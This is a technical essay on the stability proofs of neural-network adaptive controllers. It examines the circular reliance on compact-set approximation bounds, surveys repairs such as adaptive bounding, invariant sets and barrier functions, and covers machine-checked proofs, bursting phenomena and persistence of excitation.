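Every bound for the quadrotor relies on a limit on the reconstruction error. That limit comes from a function approximation theorem and holds only while the plant's state stays inside a fixed region. The robot-arm controller that Lewis, Yeşildirek and Liu published in 1996 is a good case to study because they specified the region and tried to prove that the arm never leaves it. *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, by Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek (1999), presents the design and its proof at length.

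### Adjusting the hidden layer

The boat's network and the drone's adjust only their output weights. Ortega (1995), in *Some remarks on adaptive neuro-fuzzy systems*, objected that this restriction loses the potential power of neural networks as function approximators. Lewis and colleagues quote a result by Barron that, with $L$ fixed basis functions and $n$ inputs, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than $L^{-2/n}$. Networks with adjustable hidden weights can beat this limit. The network for a two-joint arm has ten inputs, so halving the limit takes 32 times as many basis functions. Lewis and colleagues point out that a designer can make up for a poor fit by raising the feedback gain, though this leaves less for the network to do.

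Ortega also remarked that the stability proofs for such networks follow immediately from established results in adaptive control. In a proof, a network with fixed basis functions can be treated as an ordinary adaptive controller with many parameters. The 1996 design goes further by also adjusting the hidden weights.

One joint and one hidden neuron are enough to show the method. Let $m$ be the joint's inertia, $e$ its angle minus the desired angle, and $s = \dot{e} + \lambda e$ the filtered error, as for the drone. If $f(x)$ is the torque that would hold $s$ constant, then $m\dot{s} = \tau - f(x)$. The controller applies

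$$\tau = \hat{w}\,\phi(\hat{v}x) - ks,$$

where $\phi$ is an S-shaped function, $\hat{v}$ the hidden weight and $\hat{w}$ the output weight. The error in $\hat{w}$ multiplies a known signal, as before. But $\hat{v}$ sits inside $\phi$, where the cancellation of the ideal proof does not work. The designers therefore expand $\phi$ in a Taylor series around the current weight. With $\tilde{v} = \hat{v} - v^*$,

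$$\phi(v^*x) = \phi(\hat{v}x) - \phi'(\hat{v}x)\,\tilde{v}x + \text{remainder}.$$

The middle term is linear in $\tilde{v}$, and the controller can calculate the slope $\phi'$ from signals it already has. Writing $\hat{\phi}$ and $\hat{\phi}'$ for the values at the current weight, and sorting the terms, gives

$$m\dot{s} = -ks + \tilde{w}\left(\hat{\phi} - \hat{\phi}'\hat{v}x\right) + \tilde{v}\,\hat{w}\hat{\phi}'x + d.$$

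The update laws cancel the two terms in $\tilde{w}$ and $\tilde{v}$, and each also contains the fading leakage of e-modification:

$$\dot{\hat{w}} = -\gamma\left(\hat{\phi} - \hat{\phi}'\hat{v}x\right)s - \gamma\sigma|s|\hat{w}, \qquad \dot{\hat{v}} = -\gamma\,\hat{w}\hat{\phi}'x\,s - \gamma\sigma|s|\hat{v}.$$

Apart from the leakage, the law for $\hat{v}$ is backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with several layers, with $s$ as the error signal. The minus signs, which weren't there for the boat, appear because this network supplies a torque, whereas the boat's network estimates a force to subtract. In an arm with several joints, the inertia changes with posture. The proof uses $\tfrac{1}{2}s^TM(q)s$ as the first part of $V$, where $M(q)$ is the inertia matrix. In a rigid arm, the extra terms this creates cancel exactly against the Coriolis and centripetal forces, so the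 designer doesn't have to know $M$.

The remaining term, $d$, contains the reconstruction error, outside disturbances, the Taylor remainder and a term in which the output-weight error multiplies the ideal hidden weight. The Taylor remainder can be large. Suppose $\phi = \tanh$ and the current weight is zero. If the ideal weight makes $v^*x$ equal to 0.5, the linear estimate is 0.5 and the true value is 0.46. If $v^*x$ is 3, the estimate is 3 and the true value is 0.995, so the remainder is about 2, although the neuron's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

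Lewis and colleagues show that

$$|d| \le C_0 + C_1|\tilde{Z}| + C_2|\tilde{Z}||s|,$$

where $\tilde{Z}$ collects the errors of all the weights. They add a feedback term, with a gain proportional to $|\hat{Z}| + Z_B$, to absorb the last part. Here $Z_B$ is a known limit on the size of the ideal weights. The filtered error then ends up near or below

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(C_0 + \frac{\sigma}{4}\left(Z_B + \frac{C_1}{\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

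With one adjustable layer, a smaller $\sigma$ always reduces the corresponding bound. Here, expanding the square gives a term $C_1^2/4\sigma$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. The bracket is smallest at $\sigma = C_1/Z_B$, where it equals $C_0 + C_1Z_B$. Since $C_1$ is proportional to $Z_B$, the amount that adjusting the hidden layer adds to the bracket grows with the square of the size of the ideal weights.

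### The stated assumptions and the simulated arm

The theorem assumes known limits on the desired angles, velocities and accelerations (together $q_B$), on outside disturbances, and on the ideal weights. It also assumes that the network fits $f$ with a known accuracy for every input in a ball of radius $b_x$, which must be larger than $q_B$. The initial filtered error must be below a limit proportional to $b_x - q_B$, and the gain $k$ must exceed the value given by a stated formula.

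Lewis and colleagues say that the bound on the ideal weights holds in every practical situation. Some bound does exist, but the controller needs a numerical value for it because $Z_B$ appears in the control law. In their view, nobody has to determine $b_x$, and the condition merely means that the network should be large enough. They advise simulating the controller, adding neurons and simulating again until performance stops improving. But a simulation requires a model of the arm, and the controller was supposed to work without one.

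Their simulation uses an arm with two one-metre links with masses of 0.8 and 2.3 kilograms. The network has ten hidden neurons, and the parameters are $k = 20$, $\gamma = 50$, $\lambda = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. To test abrupt commands, the desired motion switches on at 0.1 seconds and off at 0.9 seconds. They report good tracking and bounded weights but give no figure for the error. In a companion test with a one-layer network, feedback alone did clearly worse than feedback with the network.

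All the weights started at zero, so feedback alone steered the arm until the network had learned something. In a network with two adjustable layers, hidden neurons that start with identical weights and learn at the same rate receive identical updates, so they remain copies of one another. Ten such neurons can fit no more functions than one can. The theorem still holds because boundedness doesn't depend on how well the network learns. But adding neurons in a simulation that starts this way mostly changes the effective learning rate, so it is a poor way to find out how many the task needs. Starting with small random hidden weights avoids the problem.

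### Starting far from the ideal weights

Two years earlier, in *Adaptively Controlling Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems Using Multilayer Neural Networks*, Chen and Liu (1994) adjusted hidden weights by plain gradient descent, with a dead zone in the update law. They used no extra terms to absorb the Taylor remainder, so their theorem is only local. The tracking error converges to the dead zone if the initial weight error, the reconstruction error and the learning rate are all small enough.

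They then tested how small the errors in the starting weights had to be. Their simulated plant has one state. One network models its unknown function, and another models its input gain. They trained both networks offline until the largest error was about 0.0013 and treated the resulting weights as ideal. Then they added a random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to every weight and ran the controller for up to 4,800 seconds.

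| Feedback gain | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 1.5$ | $\delta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | settled in 360 s | settled in 4,080 s | did not settle | did not settle | diverged |
| 16 | settled in 360 s | settled in 480 s | settled in 1,560 s | settled in 4,200 s | diverged |

Raising the feedback gain helped, but at $\delta = 2$ the loop went unstable at every gain tested. The proof's requirement of a small initial weight error therefore reflects a real limit, at least for this update law. The largest learning rate that still converged also changed roughly as the analysis predicts. It fell from 4.35 for an initial tracking error of 0.5 to 0.15 for an error of 2.5, a factor of 29, compared with 25 under the proof's inverse-square rule.

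The hidden weights may not be the only cause, though. The controller divides by its estimate of the input gain, and if that estimate is bad enough to pass through zero, the commanded input becomes infinite. The simulation doesn't separate the two causes. Chen and Liu recommend training the networks offline first, on a crude model if necessary. The 1996 design doesn't need that step, but it requires a known $Z_B$ and stronger feedback.

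### What universal approximation guarantees

Both designs take the existence of good weights from the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko, Funahashi, and Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. Let $K$ be a compact set of inputs, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Let $f$ be a continuous function on $K$, and let $\phi$ be a continuous S-shaped function. Then for every $\bar{\varepsilon} > 0$ there are a number $N$ and weights $w_i$, $v_i$ and $b_i$ such that

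$$\left|\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi(v_i^Tx + b_i)\right| < \bar{\varepsilon} \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K.$$

The theorem guarantees that a suitable $N$ exists only after the function, the set and the accuracy have been fixed. It gives no formula for $N$, and a designer who doesn't know $f$ could hardly apply one. Lewis and colleagues call the choice of $N$ for a general two-layer network an open problem. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights.

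The guarantee covers only $K$, and the fit outside it is usually bad. A sum of finitely many S-shaped functions is bounded, so no fixed network of them can follow a drag that keeps growing with the square of the speed. Gaussian bumps centred between 0 and 10 metres per second are close to zero at 20 metres per second.

Enlarging $K$ to be safe increases the approximation error unless the designer adds neurons. Suppose the network approximates $x^2$ between $-R$ and $R$ by joining points on the curve with $N$ straight pieces of equal width. The largest error is then $R^2/N^2$, so doubling $R$ with $N$ fixed quadruples the error. The constant $\bar{\varepsilon}$ in the proofs is therefore a function of the region, $\bar{\varepsilon}(R)$.

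### The circle

A proof can easily become circular here. The limit on the reconstruction error holds only if the state stays in $K$, but the reason for believing that it stays there is the bound on the tracking error, which depends on that same limit. Sun and Zou (2025), in *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation*, describe this as a dilemma for many published works, which set out to prove that the state is bounded but already require it to be. They add that using more neurons does not necessarily reduce the error if the region widens as the state moves.

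Ahn, Xiang and Zou (2020), in *Analysis on existence of compact set in neural network control*, examined whether such a set exists. Zou and Zhou (2024), in *A Novel Neural-Network-Based Consensus Protocol of Nonlinear Multiagent Systems*, note that researchers in the neighbouring field of cooperating groups of machines also usually assume that all the states lie in a compact set.

Sun and Zou grant a practical defence of the assumption, which is that physical constraints and safety limits usually confine a real plant. An arm can't rotate past its mechanical stops, for example. But a proof that relies on the stops doesn't show that the controller will keep the arm from hitting them.

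The 1996 design's condition on $k$ makes the ultimate bound on $s$ small enough to fit inside the region. From this, Lewis and colleagues conclude, rather than simply assume, that the state stays in the region and the approximation holds throughout. The conclusion does not follow, because the tracking error can grow while $V$ falls, as it did in the one-weight example.

The gain condition can require much less room than the proof needs. An example uses the one-layer version of the update law with the arm's settings of $k = 20$, $\gamma = 50$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and assumes an inertia of 1, ideal weights of length 5 and a reconstruction error of at most 1. The gain condition requires only that the region have room for a tracking error of $(0.625 + 1)/20$, or about 0.08. But $V$ may rise while the weight error is as large as 6.5, and the smallest level set of $V$ that includes all such points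 reaches a tracking error of 0.92. If the region has room for an error of 0.5, the design meets the gain condition, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the state stays inside the region.

The remedy is to fit a whole level set of $V$ into the region. Chen and Liu did this in 1994, which is one reason their theorem is only local. *Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controllers* (2019) accounts for the weight error and chooses the gain so that transients stay within the region. *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) starts the error inside a suitable set and aims to prove that it stays there. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) also restricts the initial conditions.

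### Finding a radius that works

For the one-state loop with leakage, the whole question comes down to one inequality. Let $r_d$ be the largest size of the reference signal, and let $B(R)$ be the ultimate bound on the tracking error when the reconstruction error is at most $\bar{\varepsilon}(R)$. The circle closes if the designer can find a radius $R$ with

$$R \ge r_d + B(R).$$

To see why, suppose that $V$ starts below its final level but the state leaves the region. Consider the first moment at which $|x|$ reaches $R$. Until then the state was inside the region, so $\bar{\varepsilon}(R)$ was a valid limit on the reconstruction error. The tracking error therefore stayed below $B(R)$, and $|x|$ stayed below $r_d + B(R)$, which is at most $R$. So $|x|$ cannot have reached $R$. The argument uses the limit on the reconstruction error only up to the supposed moment of exit.

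Whether a suitable $R$ exists depends on how fast the reconstruction error grows. Keep the numbers used for the quadrotor's bound, $k = 20$, $\gamma = 30$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $|W^*| = 5$, with $r_d = 1$ and with the tracking error and all the weights starting at zero. Then

$$B(R)^2 = \frac{\bar{\varepsilon}(R)^2}{60} + 0.833.$$

If the reconstruction error is at most $R^2$ within a region of radius $R$, a radius of 2.2 works. The error limit is then 4.84, $B$ is 1.11, and the state stays below 2.11, which is within the radius. Any radius between about 2.07 and 6.45 would also work. Because of the upper limit on the radius, the argument covers only initial tracking errors up to about 5.3.

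If the reconstruction error can be as large as $2R^2$, no radius works. The nearest miss is at about 2.3, where the state could reach 2.64. Enlarging the region makes matters worse, because the error limit grows faster than the room gained. (Holding $|W^*|$ at 5 is generous, too. A larger region may well need larger ideal weights.)

A designer can fix the second case by doubling the learning rate to 60, which makes a radius of 2 just enough. Doubling $k$ also works, with a radius of 2.5. For any fixed radius larger than $r_d$, raising $k$ and $\gamma$ together shrinks $B$ toward zero, so in theory some pair of gains always makes that radius sufficient, though the hardware may not tolerate those gains.

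The search for a radius failed here because the bound was crude, so the failure does not show that the boat is unstable. With the network switched off and at most one bump active at a time, the unknown function is at most $5 + 2R^2$. At $R = 1.5$ this is 9.5, so feedback alone keeps the error within 0.475 and the state within 1.475, which is less than the assumed radius of 1.5. With learning switched on, the sharper argument that puts the limit on the weight error back into the equation for $\dot{e}$ also succeeds, at a radius of 1.6.

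### Repairs, and what each one needs to know

Outside the region, the stability proof no longer applies, and the system can actually become unstable. Suppose the unknown force on the boat is $x^2$, pushing it faster, and the commanded speed is 1. Far outside the range of the bumps, the network contributes nothing and the speed obeys $\dot{x} = x^2 - 20(x-1)$. Once the speed is above about 18.9, the force exceeds the feedback and the speed grows to infinity in finite time. Any design that claims stability from every starting point needs a way to handle this.

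*Stable adaptive neural network controller* (Sanner and Slotine, 1993), a patent filed in 1991, combines two controllers. The network runs the plant inside a normal operating range, and a sliding controller with fixed parameters runs it outside. In a transition band between the two, the command is a weighted average of both controllers' outputs, so it changes smoothly. Sanner and Slotine describe the system as provably stable under all possible conditions. The sliding controller can only push the state back if it is stronger than the unknown force, so the designer has to know an upper limit on that force wherever the plant might go. For the runaway boat, the designer has to know that the force never exceeds $x^2$, or some other stated function.

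Polycarpou's adaptive bounding, from 1996, asks for less. Suppose that the error satisfies $|\varepsilon(x)| \le \psi\,p(x)$ everywhere, where the designer knows the function $p$ but not the constant $\psi$. The controller learns an estimate $\hat{\psi}$ during operation, alongside the weights, and adds the term

$$-\hat{\psi}\,p(x)\tanh\!\left(\frac{p(x)\,e}{\delta}\right)$$

to its command. This acts like the switching term of sliding-mode control, with its corner rounded off. The rounding adds at most $0.2785\,\delta\psi$ to $\dot{V}$, so the error ends in a small band and not at zero. With $p(x) = 1 + x^2$, the designer needs to know that the error grows no faster than a square, but not how steep the square is. That is still knowledge about $f$ in places where nobody may ever have driven the boat. Sun and Zou credit adaptive bounding with bringing the state back to the region where the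 network works.

Invariant-set designs aim to keep the state inside the region where the network is assumed to fit. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A DSC method for strict-feedback nonlinear systems with possibly unbounded control gain*, define the region as the set where the Lyapunov function $V$ is at most a chosen constant $p$, and choose the design parameters so that $V$ cannot rise above $p$. A continuous function has a largest and a smallest value on a compact set, so an input gain such as $e^x$, which has no upper limit overall, is bounded on this set. The result is semi-global, meaning that the designer can make the set of permitted initial states as large as desired but must fix it before choosing the gains.

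Lv and colleagues say the designer needs to know only one thing about the input gain, which is its sign. However, their control law contains a parameter that must be at least the reciprocal of the smallest input gain in the region, so a designer who knows only the sign has to guess that parameter. Yu and Chen (2023), in *Event-Triggered Neural-Network Adaptive Control for Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems*, use the same idea under the name "valid compact sets", which are regions where the local approximation is defined and the closed-loop state can remain.

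A barrier Lyapunov function builds the edge of the region into $V$. An example is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{b^2}{b^2 - e^2},$$

which is zero at $e = 0$ and grows to infinity as $|e|$ approaches $b$. If $V$ stays finite, the error never reaches $b$. *Dealing with the issues crucially related to the functionality* (2017) uses such a function in a design that confines the network's inputs to a compact set. The error has to start inside the barrier, and the usual control laws push harder without limit as it nears the edge, which no motor can do.

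Sun and Zou avoid the problem by changing what the network sees. Its input is the desired state $x_d$ in place of the actual one. They split the unknown function into two parts,

$$f(x) = f(x_d) + \left[f(x) - f(x_d)\right].$$

The network has to fit only the first part, and the desired state $x_d$ stays in a region that the designer chose, regardless of disturbances. The input carries no sensor noise, and the designer can calculate the basis functions in advance. The theorem covers every bounded starting point, with no condition on the initial weights.

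The drawback is in the second part, because the controller needs a known function that limits $|f(x) - f(x_d)|$ everywhere and goes to zero as $x$ approaches $x_d$. For a force of $cx^2$, this difference is $c|x - x_d||x + x_d|$, so the designer must know an upper limit on $c$. If the unknown function has a slope of at most $\ell$ everywhere, the feedback gain must be larger than $\ell$, which is the same condition that Hayakawa's design uses near an equilibrium. Sun and Zou also require the designer to know the sign of the input gain.

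| Method | What keeps or brings the state back | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a radius | The ultimate bound fits inside the region | How the reconstruction error grows with the region, the size of the ideal weights, and limits on the reference and the start |
| Sanner and Slotine's switch | A sliding controller takes over outside | An upper limit on the unknown force outside the region |
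| Polycarpou's adaptive bounding | An extra term whose strength the controller learns | How fast the error can grow with the state, up to a constant factor |
| Lv and colleagues' invariant set | $V$ cannot rise through a chosen level | The set of possible starts, the sign of the input gain and, in effect, its smallest value |
| Barrier function | Feedback grows near the edge | That the error starts inside |
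| Sun and Zou's desired state | The network's input cannot leave its region | A limit on how much the unknown function changes away from the desired state, and the sign of the input gain |

Each of these methods either assumes some limit on how the unknown function grows outside the region or restricts where the plant may start. For the boat, the physics of drag might justify a growth limit, and a rule against engaging the autopilot above a certain speed might justify a restriction on the starting state. An engineer can often defend one of these assumptions more easily than a compact set given without explanation.

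### Checking such proofs by machine

Reviewers can miss a circular step of this kind because it looks like a routine remark. Proof assistants are programs that accept a proof only after a small trusted core has checked every inference. In 2026, several groups used them on control theory. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, built a library that contains Lyapunov's stability theorem. Their version requires a continuous Lyapunov function $V$ and at least one level of $V$ that encloses a compact set. The proof does not use continuity of the motion, so it covers systems that jump as well as those that flow. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) contains another checked version, which requires $V$ to be non-increasing only along solutions that begin in a stated set of initial states.

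When Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) formalised a classic textbook lemma about noise filters in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, the program rejected a step that swaps the order of an infinite double sum, because the step needs a condition that the textbook leaves out. Bounded noise always meets the condition, so the lemma then holds as stated. For white noise with finite variance, which the textbook assumes, the condition and therefore the lemma hold with probability one, but a counterexample in the paper shows that they do not hold for every noise signal. They also check a small theorem about staying inside a region: if $x_{k+1} = ax_k$ and $|a| \le 1$, a state that starts between $-r$ and $r$ remains there. The proof is by induction on the time step, the discrete-time counterpart of the argument about the first moment of exit.

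Mejari and colleagues list machine-checked control proofs, including one for a controller that swings up a pendulum, but none for a neural adaptive controller. The components needed for such a proof now exist, and the circular reasoning would be hard to hide in it. Someone formalising the 1996 theorem would state the approximation property as "for every $x$ in $K$, the error is at most $\bar{\varepsilon}$". To use it at time $t$, they would have to prove that $x(t)$ is in $K$, and the proof checker would not accept "the approximation holds throughout" instead.

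They could still get around this by adding "$x(t)$ is in $K$ at all times" to the theorem's hypotheses. The program would then certify a correct proof of a much weaker theorem. Doll and Shames warn that Lean checks proofs but guarantees nothing about definitions, and Mejari and colleagues also leave users to ensure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. But the added hypothesis would at least appear in the theorem's statement, where an engineer could read it and ask whether the machine satisfies it.

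## Bursting, and the demand that signals keep varying

In the 1970s and early 1980s, engineers reported adaptive loops that ran well for long periods, such as a week, then suddenly began to oscillate and recovered without anyone touching them. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite reports by Morris and colleagues in 1977 and Fortescue and colleagues in 1981. *Self tuning regulators* (1975), a report from Lund on controllers that estimate a plant's parameters as they run, had already mentioned both extensive industrial trials and the "strange behavior of some algorithms in certain circumstances."

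Engineers call such an episode a burst. A burst is consistent with a proof of boundedness, because the error stays finite throughout. The loops in these reports had no neural network, so a burst can occur without the plant leaving the region where a network fits.

### A pole that drifts

Brian Anderson's explanation appeared in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, retold it for a plant with two unknown constants:

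$$\dot{y} + cy = bu.$$

The controller keeps estimates $\hat{b}$ and $\hat{c}$, and the designer wants the output $y$ to approach a command $r$ at the rate $d$. A suitable control law is

$$u = \frac{(\hat{c}-d)\,y + d\,r}{\hat{b}}.$$

With correct estimates, the loop becomes $\dot{y} = -d(y-r)$, which has a pole at $-d$. A deviation changes as $e^{pt}$, where $p$ is the pole, so it dies out if $p$ is negative and grows if $p$ is positive.

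When the command is constant, $y$ and $u$ are also constant once the loop has settled, and the plant equation reduces to $cy = bu$. The data then determine only the ratio $b/c$. Every pair of estimates with that ratio predicts the measurements perfectly, and on a graph of $\hat{c}$ against $\hat{b}$ these pairs form a line through the origin. The estimator corrects errors that move the estimates off this line but not movement along it, so noise and small disturbances can push the estimates a long way over several days.

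Putting $\hat{c} = c\hat{b}/b$ into the control law shows the effect on the loop:

$$\dot{y} = -\frac{bd}{\hat{b}}\,(y - r).$$

The output can rest at $y = r$ for any point on the line, so the tracking error does not reveal that the pole is moving. With $b = c = 1$ and $d = 5$, an estimate $\hat{b}$ of 0.5 puts the pole at −10, and an estimate of 0.1 puts it at −50. The loop seems to be improving because it responds faster. At $\hat{b} = -0.1$ the pole is at +50, and a deviation of one millionth grows to 1 in less than 0.3 seconds.

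The oscillation then ends the burst. Once $y$ and $u$ oscillate, their ratio varies, so the estimator can distinguish $b$ from $c$. Its estimates reach roughly the right values, the loop settles, and the drift starts again.

A designer who knows that $b$ is at least 0.1 can keep the estimate $\hat{b}$ from falling below that value, which keeps the pole negative. The pole can still reach −50, ten times the intended speed, where unmodelled dynamics may matter. If the estimate drifts upward instead, the loop becomes sluggish, with a pole at −1 when $\hat{b}$ is 5.

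### Bursts with only one unknown

A loop can burst even when there is no line to drift along. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, uses a discrete-time plant with one unknown parameter $\theta$ and a constant offset $a$ that the designer has left out:

$$y(t+1) = \theta y(t) + a + u(t), \qquad u(t) = -\hat{\theta}y(t) + y_0.$$

The loop has an equilibrium at which the output equals the set point $y_0$ but the estimate is wrong by $a/y_0$, because it has absorbed the offset. If we hold the estimate there, each step multiplies a small deviation in the output by $-a/y_0$. In one of Åström's examples, $a$ is 0.9 and $y_0$ is 1, so deviations shrink by a tenth at each step. Lowering the set point to 0.5 changes the factor to −1.8, so deviations grow. Åström's simulations of the unstable case show repeated bursts that stay bounded, because the offset matters little once the output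 is large.

Espana and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analysed almost the same loop. They describe a slow drift into the unstable range, then an explosion, a correction of the estimate while the output is large, and a decay. The drift can last very long and the other stages are brief, which fits the reports of a quiet week. Their analysis depends on the ratio of the reference to the disturbance, and they identify regulation near zero with a slight disturbance as a critical working condition.

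Sensor noise can also cause bursts, because the update law feeds it into the loop's coefficients. Åström models this with a loop whose decay rate is 1 on average but fluctuates randomly. If the variance of the fluctuation exceeds 2 per unit time, the variance of the output grows without limit, though the average output still decays.

### Persistence of excitation

The data in Anderson's example are too monotonous to identify two numbers. The general condition that rules this out is persistence of excitation. A regressor $\mu(t)$ is persistently exciting if there are positive constants $\alpha$ and $T$ such that

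$$\int_t^{t+T} \mu\mu^T\,d\tau \ge \alpha I \quad\text{for every } t \ge 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any unit vector $v$, the integral of $(v^T\mu)^2$ over every window of length $T$ must then be at least $\alpha$. No direction in the space of weights may go unexamined for longer than $T$. In Anderson's example the regressor is $(u, -y)$, and with $b = c = 1$ and a constant command, $u - y$ is zero at all times. The direction $(1,1)$ therefore gets no excitation at all.

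Emami and colleagues explain the benefit by combining the tracking error and the weight error into one vector $z$, which obeys

$$\dot{z} = \begin{bmatrix} -k & -\mu^T \\ \gamma\mu & 0 \end{bmatrix} z + \begin{bmatrix} \varepsilon \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

No regressor can make this matrix, $A$, negative definite, because its zero block makes $z^TAz$ zero whenever the tracking error is zero. Their claim that excitation guarantees negative definiteness is therefore false, but their conclusion still holds for a different reason. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, credit several authors with proving in the 1970s that, without $\varepsilon$, both errors vanish exponentially if and only if the regressor is persistently exciting. The decay comes from signals varying over a whole window of time, so no single instant has to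 provide it. Solutions of a linear equation with this property stay bounded under a bounded disturbance, so the weights can't drift even with the plain update law.

How much variation is enough depends on the disturbance. Suppose the unknown force on the boat near 5 metres per second is $w_1 + w_2(x-5)$, and the commanded speed is $5 + A\sin\omega t$. Only the wave in the speed carries information about the slope $w_2$. With $k = 20$ and $\gamma = 30$, and a wave that is slow compared with the feedback, the error in the slope decays at a rate of about

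$$\frac{\gamma A^2}{2k} = 0.75A^2 \text{ per second.}$$

A wave with an amplitude $A$ of 0.1 metres per second removes most of the error in a few minutes. At an amplitude of 0.01, the error decays with a time constant of nearly four hours. A disturbance of amplitude 0.1 in phase with the wave shifts the learned slope by $0.1/A$, which is 1 for the larger wave and 10 for the smaller. The smaller wave is therefore of little use, even though it also satisfies the integral condition.

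In Espana and Praly's single-parameter loop, a constant non-zero reference is persistently exciting, but bursts can still continue if the reference is weak relative to the disturbance.

The formula also has $k$ in the denominator, so strong feedback slows the learning. Emami and colleagues found that lowering the gain improved the quadrotor's estimates, up to a point. In a satellite example, they explain that a high gain removes the tracking error quickly and leaves a poorer signal for training. However, the printed satellite results show the opposite, with better estimates and worse tracking at high gain.

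For a linear plant, a designer can check the condition by counting frequencies in the command. Boyd and Sastry consider a standard controller that makes the plant imitate a reference model. If the controller has $N$ unknown parameters, they all converge to their correct values if and only if the command contains at least $N$ spectral lines or has a continuous spectrum. A constant counts as one line and a sinusoid as two, at $+\nu$ and $-\nu$. The plant's response to a constant gives one number, the ratio of output to input, while its response to a sinusoid gives two, the changes in amplitude and phase. A first-order plant with two unknowns needs one sinusoid, and a third-order plant with six needs three.

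This rule was a practical improvement because the older condition concerned signals inside the loop, which a designer cannot know in advance. It also covers commands with too few lines. With only $k$ lines, the estimates approach a set of dimension $N-k$ but need not settle at any point in it. For two unknowns and a constant command, that set is a line, as in Anderson's example.

### Guarantees that need excitation

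The proofs for the boat and the quadrotor differ in whether they depend on this condition.

| Guarantee | Does it need persistent excitation? |
|---|---|
| The tracking error goes to zero, with a perfect fit and no disturbance | No |
| Errors stay bounded despite a reconstruction error, with leakage, e-modification, projection or a dead zone | No |
| Errors stay bounded despite a reconstruction error, with the plain update law | Yes in general, at a sufficient level relative to the disturbance |
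| The weights approach their ideal values | Yes |
| The tracking and weight errors both shrink exponentially | Yes |

Boundedness without excitation can still allow large peaks. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved lower bounds that apply to a wide class of estimators. The measurement is $w^T\theta^*$ plus a disturbance no larger than $\delta$, and the designer knows a set $M$ that contains the true parameters $\theta^*$. The estimator must learn the true parameters whenever the data are exciting and free of disturbance. For every such estimator, some signals make the estimation error return again and again to

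$$\|w\|_\infty \max_{\theta \in M}|\theta - \theta^*| + \delta,$$

where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest size of the regressor. As the disturbance shrinks to nothing, this peak approaches a constant that depends on the designer's initial uncertainty. If the weights of a network lie in a ball of radius 5 and the ideal weights are on its surface, the peak is 10 for a regressor of length 1, however small the disturbance.

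The proof constructs the burst in two phases. In the first, the regressor varies but is so small that a disturbance within the limit can make the plant look like a different one, and the estimator learns the wrong parameters. In the second, the regressor becomes large in the direction where those parameters are most wrong. The construction still works for a smaller disturbance if the first phase is longer and its regressor is smaller.

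In Tsakalis's simulation, the plant is $\dot{y} = u + d$. For 85 time units, the command is small and the disturbance equals $-5y$, capped at 0.5 in magnitude. The controller learns a feedback gain of about +4, which suits a plant with that extra damping. Then the disturbance disappears and the command rises to 1. The loop is now close to $\dot{y} = 4y + r$, which is unstable, and a large burst follows.

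These are worst cases, with signals chosen to do harm, and they may never occur in an ordinary week at sea. But they show that no theorem can guarantee small peaks for this class of estimators without restricting the signals. A reviewer of Anderson's 1985 paper objected that algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich do not burst. Tsakalis's result implies that an algorithm that avoids such bursts for every signal must violate one of the result's assumptions, such as the assumption that the algorithm learns the true parameters from every exciting set of clean data.

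Slow changes in the plant can cause a burst even without a disturbance. While the regressor is zero, the plant's parameters can change without affecting any measurement, so the estimates are out of date when the signals return.

### Networks learn where the machine has been

Counting frequencies doesn't work for the boat's row of Gaussian bumps, because excitation there depends on which speeds the boat visits. In *Persistency of excitation in identification using radial basis function approximants* (1992; journal version 1995), Kurdila, Narcowich and Ward showed that the regressor of such a network is persistently exciting under "a kind of 'ergodic' condition", which roughly means that the path must keep returning to the neighbourhood of every unit's centre. In *On the persistency of excitation in radial basis function network identification* (1995), Gorinevsky also stated conditions directly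 on the network's inputs.

Few working machines visit every centre. Suppose the boat patrols at 4 to 6 metres per second, and one bump, $e^{-(x-9)^2}$, is centred at 9. At those speeds, the bump's output never exceeds about 0.0001. The integral condition could still hold, because a Gaussian is never exactly zero, but with $k = 20$ and $\gamma = 30$ the slowest part of the learning would have a time constant of at least 1.4 years.

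Full coverage becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With seven grid points per input, a network needs 343 units for three inputs and about 282 million for the ten inputs of the two-joint robot arm.

*Persistence of excitation, RBF approximation and periodic orbits* (2005) relies on only partial excitation. If the units sit on a regular grid, a periodic path within the grid can excite the units near it, and the network becomes accurate in a local region along the path. Wang and Hill developed this into a method of learning from neural control in 2006. *Adaptive Formation Learning Control for Cooperative AUVs under Complete Uncertainty* (2024) applies the method to groups of underwater vehicles and proves convergence only for the local weights. Its theorem also assumes that the network's inputs never leave a compact set.

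A change of task can therefore undo most of the benefit. If the boat has to run at 9 metres per second, the weights for that speed still have their starting values, or whatever leakage has left of them. Learning begins again, with transients like those of the first day and possibly at a speed where errors do more harm. Local units at least protect what the network learned at 5 metres per second, whereas in a network of S-shaped units, adjusting a weight at one speed can change the output at all the others.

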